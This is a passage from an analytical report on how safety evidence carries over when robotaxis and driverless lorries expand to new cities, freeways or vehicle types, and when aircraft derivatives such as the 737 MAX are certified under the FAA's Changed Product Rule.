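Faster validation would not be an improvement if it let less safe cars onto the road. Waymo publishes crash rates for its five oldest cities, covering 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. The table shows crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault.

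| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 62–78% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 87–93% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 55–74% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 71–92% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 74–95% |

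Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that federal regulators require. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the same counties, leaving out freeways. It raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo cars drive most. The ranges in the table come from applying a standard method for rare events to the crash counts implied by Waymo's rates and miles. They are somewhat too narrow because the calculation assumes the human rate is exact.

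Human drivers' crash rates vary more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's all lie between 0.52 and 0.86. Even if Waymo's true rate were the same everywhere, differences this large would occur by chance almost one time in five. By the reasoning in the previous section, a system that performs this consistently needs less new evidence in each city. With five old cities and this little variation, an assessor could be 95% confident that a sixth would meet the target if the target were about 1.7 times the typical rate. Human drivers in Phoenix, who have the lowest crash rate of the five human groups, crash about 2.9 times as often as Waymo's cars typically do.

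For injuries of any severity, the record might support opening a sixth city with little local mileage, as long as it resembled the first five. None of those five gets much snow, so Denver doesn't clearly qualify. The result also depends on what counts as the same standard. If Waymo had to beat local drivers by a fixed margin, its performance would look much less consistent across cities. The reduction is clearly larger in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, mainly because Waymo estimates that human drivers crash much more often in San Francisco.

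Serious crashes give weaker evidence. Waymo reports 95% fewer of them overall, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. It had none in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A car no safer than a human driver would have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes there. A specific failure can also be hard to see in averages. For example, Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, which has led to federal investigations.

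The only independent figures are less favorable to Waymo. They come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. Its researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial incidents, and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. With so few crashes, the 95% range for that reduction is roughly 59% to 75%, allowing only for chance.

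IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. IIHS includes crashes that only damage property, so its reductions could be smaller than Waymo's figures for injuries without contradicting them. The gap for San Francisco is still very large. Waymo gives extra weight to busy districts, where everyone crashes more, which may explain some of the gap. The early years that IIHS studied also include Waymo's first driverless miles in Austin, when the system had the least local experience. An assessor who used only the IIHS figures would see more variation between cities and have reason to ask for more local evidence.

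Crash data also arrive too late to help decide whether to open a city. Service opened in Atlanta in June 2025, but an earlier edition of the figures left the city out because Waymo had driven too few miles there. It first appeared in Waymo's *From the road* analysis of June 2026. Waymo has not yet included any of the ten cities it entered in 2026, where validation was quickest. The stable rates in the five older cities are reassuring about the driving system, but they cannot show whether validation was as thorough for the faster launches.

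### Aurora's truck routes

Aurora Innovation runs driverless lorries between fixed terminals, mostly on motorways. Each new route is a new domain, though a much simpler one than a city. Aurora planned to start commercial service by the end of 2024 but postponed it to April 2025 while it completed the safety case. It began driverless haulage between Dallas and Houston that spring.

The second route, 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, followed six months later. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Aurora Heads into 2026 with Big Plans on Tap* reports Aurora's view that no American self-driving company had reached a second market so quickly. By February 2026, less than four months after the second route opened, Aurora had ten routes, and the time between new routes had fallen from years to months and then to weeks.

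The ten routes overlap, however, so they amount to fewer than ten separate domains. Aurora's announcement, which Human Progress reprinted, names five pairs of cities, so the company appears to count each direction as a route. One pair, Fort Worth and Phoenix, combines two others, Fort Worth to El Paso and El Paso to Phoenix. Aurora had probably done most of the local work for this 1,000-mile route when it validated the two shorter ones.

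Even so, Aurora had to validate the two directions of the same road separately. When it launched the run to El Paso, its chief executive said the company was still validating the return trip, according to Trucking Dive. The other carriageway has different junctions, slip roads and signs. The return leg was nearly ready by then, so the second direction evidently took much less time than a new route would have.

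Aurora ran more than four million tests before approving the software for its February expansion. The average of more than 400,000 for each of the ten routes is misleading because a single test, such as how the lorry brakes on a wet road, can support every route. Most of the testing cost is shared across routes, and it recurs with each major release. Identifying a trend would require equivalent counts for earlier releases and a way to tell routine tests from difficult ones, since four million cheap simulations could cost less than a few weeks on a test track.

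Each new route has to be mapped, but Aurora has reduced the work this takes. The company says it can now build the map from a single manual drive, with software doing most of what people used to do by hand. The drive from Fort Worth to El Paso takes about ten hours, so a driver could collect the data for that route in one long day. The reduction would be smaller in a city, where no single drive covers every street. Someone also has to check the finished map, because a lane mapped in the wrong place is a hazard.

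New hardware requires more safety work, regardless of the number of routes. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Aurora had to complete a safety case for a new fleet of International lorries before it could run them without an observer. Paccar, which made the earlier lorries, had asked for an observer because they contained prototype parts. When Aurora opened its second route, it had five driverless lorries and had covered just over 100,000 driverless miles, too few to estimate even the rate of ordinary crashes. Its quick expansion shows how fast it could satisfy its own safety case, but there is not yet enough driving to check whether that standard was right.

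### Tesla, Baidu and Waymo's plans abroad

Tesla should in principle need less local work than Waymo because its system relies on cameras and doesn't use the detailed street maps that Waymo prepares for each city. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. A few weeks later, Axios still described Tesla and Amazon's Zoox as mostly in testing. Tesla's unsupervised mileage is far smaller than Waymo's. IIHS found that Waymo was the only company to volunteer its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others. Tesla may have found a cheaper way to enter cities, but it would need to publish its mileage as well as its crashes before anyone could confirm that its approach is equally safe.

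In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service reported a presence in 22 cities and about 140 million kilometres (87 million miles) of fully driverless travel by late 2025. That is around 4 million miles per city, compared with 34 million for Waymo at the end of the same year. The comparison is weak evidence about the cost of meeting a given standard, because a presence can mean anything from a small test fleet to a full commercial service, and Chinese cities set their own permit conditions.

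Waymo's plans outside the United States suggest that its recent pace may not last. In October 2026 it was preparing to enter Toronto and aimed to carry its first riders there in 2028, at least 14 months later. In San Diego, it carried its first riders ten months after a public announcement. Toronto's long, snowy winters or its different regulators could account for the extra time.

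## What happens when the kind of driving changes?

Waymo's cars face mostly the same hazards when they move to a new city, but different ones when they move onto freeways. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour needs nearly seven times the braking distance it needs at 25, and if its software can't determine what to do, stopping in the lane may be the most dangerous choice. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge, reports that the industry nevertheless assumed for years that freeways would be the easy part, because they have no jaywalkers and no left turns across oncoming traffic.

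### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo tested on freeways for years before it sold rides on them. By January 2024, its cars and lorries had driven millions of freeway miles with a specialist on board, and it was about to let employees ride on Phoenix freeways with nobody at the wheel (Waymo, *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing*, 2024). It opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, after logging millions of freeway miles with employees and guests (Waymo, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025).

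Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that the cars used the same software and sensors on freeways as on city streets, with extra simulation and closed-course tests. A freeway mile may be easier to drive than a city mile, but freeways need these extra tests partly because each mile provides less evidence. CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway* (2025) cites Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo software engineer, who explains that critical events are rarer on freeways, so engineers get fewer chances to see how the system handles them.

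The trouble came from roadworks.

| Date and place | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April 2026, Phoenix | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, six times in all | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures |
| 18 May, Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction | Stopped freeway rides, then updated the software of every driverless car |
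| 5 November, Bay Area | Three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 | Stopped freeway rides in every market, after a state order |

Waymo described the spring incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The April correction dealt with closures that Waymo could know about in advance. It probably could not have prevented the May incidents, in which the cars failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June software addressed both problems and also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help.

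Waymo let cars back onto freeways on 25 June and had updated all 3,871 cars by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public freeway rides returned on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* quotes Waymo as saying that it was resuming service everywhere, "including areas with construction".

The Route 101 incident happened on 5 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". A spokesperson told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that the new incidents came after the restrictions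 and corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Service on surface streets continued at more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101. At the end of November, Planetizen still described the freeway service as paused, and the state had set no date for lifting its order.

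### Why the repair looked good enough

Suppose that no Waymo car entered a closed construction zone between 29 July and 5 November. Those 99 days of public service would be only weak evidence that the new software had reduced such entries. The first entry listed in Waymo's recall report came five months after the November 2025 launch, and the report lists entries on three of the first 187 days of service, or one day in every 62. At that rate, Waymo had a one-in-five chance of going 99 days without an entry even if the new software had made no difference. It would have needed about six months without one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all.

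This assumes that the cars drove as many freeway miles per day after the repair as before it, which is only a guess. It also counts days and ignores how many cars were involved each time. Every car runs the same software, so seven cars that make the same mistake on the same day are closer to one failure than to seven.

Testing before the launch had the same weakness. Five million test miles without a car entering a closure would show, with 95% confidence, only that cars do so less than once every 1.7 million miles. If a tenth of Waymo's weekly rides included ten miles of freeway, the fleet would drive that distance in just over three weeks. These figures are invented, but they show how a test programme that seems long to engineers can fail to rule out a mistake that the public would see every month.

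Companies can also collect evidence besides miles driven without incident. Waymo could build dozens of mock roadworks on a test track and run its cars through each one, which would reveal far more about how they handle roadworks than ordinary freeway driving does. But it is hard to choose layouts that resemble the ones the cars have yet to encounter.

On 6 May, Waymo filed a separate recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Here too, a higher speed limit changed how the car responded to a hazard it had detected. About two weeks later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026).

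### Costs that arrive after launch

A November 2025 estimate of the cost of validating freeway driving would have left out substantial later costs. In Phoenix, where rides came back first, the May pause lasted about ten weeks, or a fifth of the service's first year. During that time, Waymo's engineers had to find the causes, write and check new software, and report to federal and state regulators. Social media comments that Gizmodo saw suggest that Waymo also lost some customers to Uber.

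Some of these costs grow as the company expands. When three cars made a mistake near Burlingame, Waymo closed its freeway service in five markets because all five relied on the same system. If it had offered freeway rides only in the Bay Area, it would have lost one market's freeway revenue. The engineering work to fix a shared fault costs about the same however many cities a company serves, but the lost revenue grows with the number of cities. So even if each launch gets cheaper, the expected cost of a fault found later can rise.

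The state treated freeways as a separate part of the operational design domain, so Waymo did not have to validate its service on city streets again. This kept down the cost of safety assurance.

### School buses

A software change can invalidate earlier safety evidence even when the roads stay the same. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses that had their red lights flashing, then drove on before the buses had finished loading or unloading.

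NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's software already had features that kept the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could determine that a correctly stopped car was in the bus's way, and move it.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known violation came on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

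The violations that attracted the most attention were in Austin, but every driverless Waymo car had the faulty release, so they could have happened in any of the company's cities. A cluster in one city may reflect closer monitoring, since a district with cameras on its school buses will catch violations that others miss. The priority-vehicle features were older than the August release, but they caused this behaviour only after it.

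Waymo's long record of encounters with school buses before mid-September would have been a poor guide to what its cars did the following week. More generally, Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove, because Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing.

Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said in February 2026 that the correction was not a total fix because each encounter with a bus is different, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Austin's school district had continued to report violations after the update. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, opened another in January 2026.

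In both the school-bus and freeway faults, the software had two sensible goals and prioritized the wrong one. With the school bus, the goals were to keep out of its way and to stay stopped for it. On the freeway, they were to avoid other hazards and to stay out of the roadworks. Engineers could test each goal alone and find nothing wrong. A new kind of driving adds new goals, and each can conflict with the existing ones.

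### Lorries on private roads and highways

By the end of June 2026, Kodiak AI, which makes driving systems for lorries, had 35 lorries working without anyone in the cab in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. It now wants to move to a harder kind of driving, long-haul routes on highways.

According to Kodiak AI (2026), Kodiak uses the same AI architecture on highways and in the Permian Basin but writes a separate safety case for each operating environment. The highway case builds on the finished Permian Basin case, and the company publishes the percentage of the highway case's claims and evidence that is "materially complete".

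| End of month, 2026 | Share of highway safety case complete |
|---|---|
| February | 84% |
| April | 86% |
| July | 91% |
| August | 93% |

At two percentage points a month, the last 7% of the claims would take until the middle of December, which just fits Kodiak's plan to launch by the end of the year. But most of the claims left in September were for final verification and validation, and each could take longer than the earlier ones. The percentage completed can also fall if a late hazard analysis adds claims.

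The measure does not distinguish between evidence Kodiak carried over from the Permian Basin and evidence it produced for highways. If the company reported how many claims it reused unchanged, how many it adapted and how many were new, that would be one of the industry's best measurements of evidence transfer. Kodiak's figures do show that a system already working without drivers needed at least six months of further assurance for a different kind of road. Aurora added routes within weeks of each other, but its lorries stayed on the same kind of road.

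In July 2023, Waymo put its driverless lorries on hold, saying that its taxi business was growing quickly and it wanted to concentrate its money and staff there. It reported no technical failure, so this is not a clear case of safety evidence failing to transfer from one vehicle to another. But the commercial and technical reasons overlap. Lorries have their own braking distances and blind spots, so they need a good deal of separate assurance, and pausing the work saved Waymo that expense.

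Some of the lorry work proved useful anyway. When Waymo began its driverless freeway tests in Phoenix six months later, it said its experience with cars and lorries had taught it to handle everyday freeway driving and informed its approach to rare events. Judging from the roadworks, that experience transferred better to everyday driving than to rare events.

### Driving on the left

London and Tokyo would change the driving in another way, because traffic there keeps to the left. In June 2026, Waymo planned to launch in both cities by the end of the year, its first launches outside the United States, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. In mid-November, its service still covered 15 cities, all American, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo began in Tokyo in 2025 with people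 driving its cars manually. It starts the same way in American cities, so we can infer little from this about how much of its American evidence it expects to reuse.

Evidence about brakes, sensors and pedestrian recognition should transfer well, but evidence about junctions is more doubtful. Weighting old miles by how often each condition occurs in the new place assumes that the car is equally likely to fail in a given condition in both places. That assumption is questionable for almost every turn, roundabout and overtaking manoeuvre when the car drives on the other side of the road, because it has to expect traffic from a different direction. Engineers could mirror recordings of American traffic to create practice scenarios, but the signs and road markings would be wrong.

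Countries that drive on the left also differ from America in other ways, such as narrower streets and different right-of-way rules, so a slow launch in London would not show how much of the delay came from driving on the left.

### Rare events and fleet-wide repairs

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, has long argued that rare, unfamiliar events limit how safe these systems can become. Developers deal with common situations early, which leaves a very long list of unusual ones. Each is so rare that a test programme may never include it, but together they are common enough to cause accidents. Developers can then spend years fixing them one at a time with little effect.

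The strength of his argument depends on how long the list is. Suppose the cars in two fleets each fail once per million miles. The first fleet has ten kinds of failure and the second has 10,000, all equally likely. Each fleet drives 100 million miles, and its engineers permanently fix each kind of failure the first time they see it.

| | Ten kinds of failure | 10,000 kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
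| How often each kind occurs | Once per 10 million miles | Once per 10 billion miles |
| Kinds repaired after 100 million miles | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Reduction in the failure rate | Over 99% | About 1% |

The second company's engineers have made ten times as many repairs, with almost no effect. The miles the company has already driven are also poor evidence for a new domain, since moving from city streets to freeways could replace thousands of items on a repair list that its engineers had barely started.

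Operators reasonably reply that a software repair improves every car, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. Waymo corrected the school-bus fault across its whole fleet within 12 days of starting to install the new software. A larger fleet also meets rare events sooner, so cities where service starts later benefit from surprises in earlier ones. One repair may also cover many items on the list. If engineers teach a car to recognise cones in general, they don't have to deal with each arrangement separately.

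But the same arrangement also spreads mistakes. The August release carried the school-bus fault to most of the fleet at once. The reply also assumes that repairs work, yet Waymo's cars entered another closed construction zone after two rounds of corrections. Waymo has not explained what went wrong on Route 101. The June software may not have covered that kind of roadworks, which would support Koopman, or it may have been supposed to handle the situation, which would point to poor checking of the repair.

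Both sides are probably partly right. Waymo's injury-crash rates are similar across its five oldest cities, as we would expect if its cars handle common hazards well wherever they go. Its trouble with roadworks, floods and school buses fits Koopman's account of the hazards that remain once the common ones are handled.

These cases are a biased sample, because Waymo has to report safety defects to NHTSA and passers-by film its cars' mistakes, but nobody reports a car driving past cones correctly. The entries that Waymo and California have described in detail were all in Phoenix or the Bay Area. Waymo's cars in Los Angeles, Miami and Austin may have handled freeway roadworks well, or may have met fewer of them. Company announcements are biased the other way, since Kodiak has more reason to publicise a rising percentage than a stalled one.

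The freeway case is still strong evidence that a system with an excellent record in cities can pass its maker's checks for another kind of driving and then fail, and that the first repairs may not hold. To estimate how often that happens, we would need Waymo to publish how many freeway construction zones its cars have encountered. The 16 entries described so far would be alarming if the total were 20,000 (one failure in 1,250), but much less so if it were two million.

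## Is a derivative aircraft cheaper to certify?

Robotaxi companies mostly decide for themselves how much old evidence counts in a new place, whereas aviation regulators have a published rule for how much of an old approval still applies after an aircraft is changed. The rule makes derivatives, which are new models added to an existing approval, considerably cheaper for regulators to review than new aircraft. But Boeing's latest derivatives have taken longer to approve than some of its new designs did a generation ago.

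A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. A manufacturer that changes its own design can apply for an amended type certificate. Boeing did this to add the 737-7 and 737-10 to a certificate that dates from 1967. Other companies usually apply for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to another company's aircraft, such as a new autopilot.

### How much of the old approval survives

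The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote its certification procedures in 2000 because manufacturers were bringing out fewer completely new designs and more aircraft with many accumulated changes, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000). The resulting rule, section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, is usually called the Changed Product Rule.

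1. The FAA decides whether the change is so extensive that it would have to investigate substantially the whole aircraft again. If so, the applicant needs a new type certificate, under the eCFR's *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate*.
2. If not, the change and every area it affects must, by default, meet the safety rules in force on the date of the application.
3. The FAA decides whether the change is significant. It always is if the aircraft loses its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. If the change is not significant, the applicant may use older rules, generally as far back as those in the original certificate.
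4. Even when a change is significant, older rules can still apply to areas it does not affect. They can also apply to affected areas where the latest rule would add little safety or would be impractical.
5. If no existing rule adequately covers a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

If a manufacturer fits heavier engines to an old airliner and the FAA finds the change significant, the engine mounts, wing structure and handling would have to meet current rules, while the passenger seats could keep their old approval. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the purpose is to evaluate a change and its effects without certifying the whole product again. The agency had amended the rule in 2012 to make this clearer.

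Some of the saving comes from reusing evidence, and some comes from meeting an older standard, as when a manufacturer avoids a new requirement because complying with it would be impractical. Only reusing evidence lowers the cost of assurance at a fixed level of safety.

The rule also limits how long a manufacturer can keep making small changes to the same design. The FAA has to judge each change together with all relevant earlier ones, so a modest tenth change could be significant even if the first nine were not.

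Delay can reduce the saving too. According to the eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*, an application to change an airliner is valid for five years. If approval takes longer, the applicant has to file again or choose a later application date, and that date determines the default standards. Boeing began certifying the 737-7 in 2018 and finished in August 2026. Unless the FAA granted an exemption, the application date used to set the 737-7's default standards was August 2021 or later.

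### What Europe charges

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2347* (2025) sets the fees that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has charged since January 2026. The table shows the annual fees for aircraft weighing between 55 and 150 tonnes, a class that includes the 737. Derivatives fall under the fees for major changes, which include a model fee and four rates that depend on how extensive the change is.

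| Application | Annual fee | Share of the fee for a new type |
|---|---|---|
| New type certificate | €2,377,030 | 100% |
| Supplemental certificate, complex significant | €955,960 | 40% |
| Major change, complex significant | €672,590 | 28% |
| Major change, model fee | €84,070 | 3.5% |
| Major change, significant | €54,800 | 2.3% |
| Major change, standard | €15,090 | 0.6% |

The annual fee for the most demanding kind of major change is 28% of the fee for a new type, while the fee for a standard major change is less than 1%. For some other aircraft, the most demanding kind saves less, with a fee that is 39% of the new-type fee above 150 tonnes and 86% between 2.7 and 5.7 tonnes.

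EASA charges these fees for each year that an application stays open, so the total depends on how long certification takes. At 2026 prices, a new type that took five years would cost €11.9 million in fees. A complex significant change that took five years would cost €3.4 million, or 28% as much, not counting any model fee. If the change took eight years, it would cost €5.4 million, or 45% as much as the five-year new type.

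The figures leave out the applicant's own engineers, test aircraft and laboratory work, which cost far more. They are flat fees, so a manufacturer pays the same annual fee for its fifth derivative as for its first, even if it and the regulator have become quicker at the work. EASA may combine several changes into one application, but only if they concern the same type design.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 319/2014* (2014) set EASA's fee for a standard supplemental certificate on an aircraft of the 737's size at €10,280. The fee is now €18,340, which is 78% higher, while consumer prices in the EU rose by roughly a third. The fee for a simple certificate also rose by 78%, which suggests that EASA raised all its fees for these certificates by the same proportion. The increase is therefore poor evidence of how many hours each kind of approval takes.

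The same regulation also covers aircraft that another country's authority has already certified. EASA can rely on part of that authority's work under an agreement between the two sides, and it adjusts its fees to match the smaller workload. A manufacturer that sells the same aircraft in many countries can therefore avoid paying for a full investigation in each of them, as long as the regulators continue to trust each other.

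### Hours and years in America

The FAA does not charge American manufacturers for type certification, but it has reported that its staff spent 200,000 hours on the Boeing 787, a new type, and 110,000 on the 737 MAX, a derivative. By this measure, the derivative took 55% as much work.

The comparison understates the work of certifying the 737 MAX. The FAA grounded the fleet after two of the planes crashed, and by August 2020 it had spent more than 60,000 further hours reviewing the aircraft. Adding these raises the total to 170,000 hours, or 85% of the 787's 200,000. The FAA also grounded the 787 after certification, for about three months in 2013, because of battery failures, and the 200,000 hours do not include the review that followed. Neither total includes the hours Boeing's own employees spent on checks the FAA had delegated to them.

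Elapsed time is a weaker proxy for cost, but records of it go back further. The FAA has said that derivatives typically take three to five years to certify and new types five to nine. The table covers a longer period, from each Boeing aircraft's commercial launch to its FAA approval, which includes design and construction.

| Aircraft | Kind | Launch | Approval | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100 | New type | February 1965 | December 1967 | 2.8 |
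| 737-300 | Derivative | March 1981 | November 1984 | 3.7 |
| 777-200 | New type | October 1990 | April 1995 | 4.5 |
| 737-700 | Derivative | November 1993 | November 1997 | 4.0 |
| 787-8 | New type | April 2004 | August 2011 | 7.3 |
| 737-8 | Derivative | August 2011 | March 2017 | 5.5 |
| 737-10 | Derivative | June 2017 | October 2026 | 9.3 |

Until 2017, derivatives took somewhat less time to certify than new types of about the same period. The 737-700 took 88% as long as the 777, and the 737-8 took 75% as long as the 787. These are small time savings for planes that kept so much of an old design, and the 737 is also smaller and simpler than the 777 and 787.

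Each of the 737 derivatives in the table took longer than the one before. Boeing had more experience with the 737 each time, so under a simple learning curve each should have taken less time. Stricter safety standards probably explain some of the increase, and each new version also contained more technology. Supplier problems delayed the 787, so not all of its seven years were spent on assurance.

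### What the 737 MAX reused

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's A320. Boeing kept the 737's basic fuselage and layout and fitted larger engines further forward on the wing. It also wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the new version without simulator training. That would save airlines a lot of money, but it gave Boeing a reason to keep the differences between the two versions small.

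The new engines made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing had already used a system of the same name on a military tanker, where it compared readings from two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but on the 737 MAX, MCAS acted on readings from only one.

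Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed, where it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing, engineers extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the increase.

Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise a familiar kind of tail malfunction and respond within about four seconds. Boeing tested this in a simulator without reproducing a failed sensor, which would also have set off several other alarms. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two airliners. The crews lost control, and 346 people died.

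The old 737's long safety record was good evidence about many parts of the MAX, but poor evidence about how pilots would cope with a system that the old aircraft did not have. The Changed Product Rule works only if somebody identifies which assumptions behind the original certification a change has made invalid. For the MAX, the people deciding how much to re-examine did not recognise that one of those assumptions no longer held.

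The American grounding lasted 20 months. In January 2020, Boeing estimated its cost at more than $18 billion, including compensation for airlines and slower production. That estimate excludes most losses to airlines and suppliers, and all losses to the victims' families. Boeing had earlier told the FAA that bringing the 737's cockpit alerts fully up to a newer standard would cost more than $10 billion, and the FAA had let it keep parts of the old system. Better alerts might not have prevented the crashes, so the $10 billion is not necessarily what it would have cost to avoid them. Still, the figures show that wrongly reusing one piece of an approval can cost more than it saves the manufacturer.

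### What changed after the crashes

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. The act also gives the agency more control over the company employees who carry out checks on its behalf. It directed the FAA to re-examine the Changed Product Rule so that reviewers would consider an altered aircraft as a whole, and barred the agency after December 2022 from certifying airliners without modern crew alerts.

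The FAA has changed how it applies the rule more than it has changed the rule. The eCFR lists only one amendment to section 21.101 between the passage of the law and August 2026, made in February 2024 as part of a regulation on fuel efficiency. The two tests that make a change automatically significant remain in place.

The alerting deadline would have applied to the 737-7 and 737-10, which were still waiting for approval. Congress exempted them in December 2022, on condition that Boeing add an improved system for measuring the wing's angle to the air and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing also has to fit these features to MAX aircraft already in service. Certifying a derivative can therefore add costs to earlier models, which a calculation based only on the newest model would leave out.

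The FAA approved the 737-7 on 3 August 2026. Reuters' *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* (2026) reports that the agency required updated flight-control software, updated crew alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. The old anti-ice system could overheat and damage the engine housing if pilots left it on in dry air. MAX aircraft already in service had the same flaw, so the work on the 737-7 should make them safer too.

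The 737-7 took about eight years to certify. The certification programme began in 2018 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*) and included 441 test flights and 686 hours of testing (Corry, 2026, *EIGHT years later*). On a simple view of reuse, the 737-7 should have been one of the cheapest airliners to approve, because it is the smallest member of a family whose first model Boeing had already certified.

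The FAA approved the 737-10, the largest model, on 20 October, eleven weeks after the 737-7. Boeing (2026) reported nearly 1,000 test flights for the 737-10, more than twice as many as for the 737-7. The short gap probably reflects shared work on alerts and anti-ice equipment, but the flight count suggests that the 737-10 still needed a lot of testing of its own. It has a longer fuselage and new landing gear, and it was the first model with the improved angle-of-attack measurement. The first delivery, to the Canadian airline WestJet, is expected in 2027 (Werner, 2026, *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*).

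The 777X is the more extreme case. It is a derivative of an aircraft that took less than five years from launch to approval, but it has new engines and a new composite wing with folding tips. Boeing announced it in 2013 and is about seven years behind the original schedule (Wicho, *Emirates dice que no está dispuesta a aceptar ninguno de los primeros* (2026)). In late October 2026, Boeing still expected to deliver the first 777-9 in 2027, and certification flights were continuing (Airways, *Boeing Reports US$697m Q3 Commercial Operating Loss as Group Generates Cash* (2026)). A month later, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as heading for another delay. Lufthansa's first deliveries have slipped to the second quarter of 2027 (ch-aviation, *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27*).

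Regulators can certify a changed part separately so that it doesn't delay the rest of an aircraft's certification. GE Aerospace found that a seal in the 777X's new engine wore out sooner than expected, and redesigned it. KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* reports that the FAA is certifying the new seal separately while other certification work continues on engines with the old one. If the FAA had required the new seal for every test, a problem with one part could have stopped the whole programme.

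The post-2018 approvals do not show how much work certifying a derivative requires. The pandemic interrupted them, and investigators were examining Boeing's factories after a panel blew out of a 737-9 in January 2024. Part of the extra work also made up for checks that the FAA and Boeing should have done on the first MAX. The next derivative could be quicker to certify if the extra work was a one-off, but no one can yet tell how much of it was.

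### Garmin's Autoland

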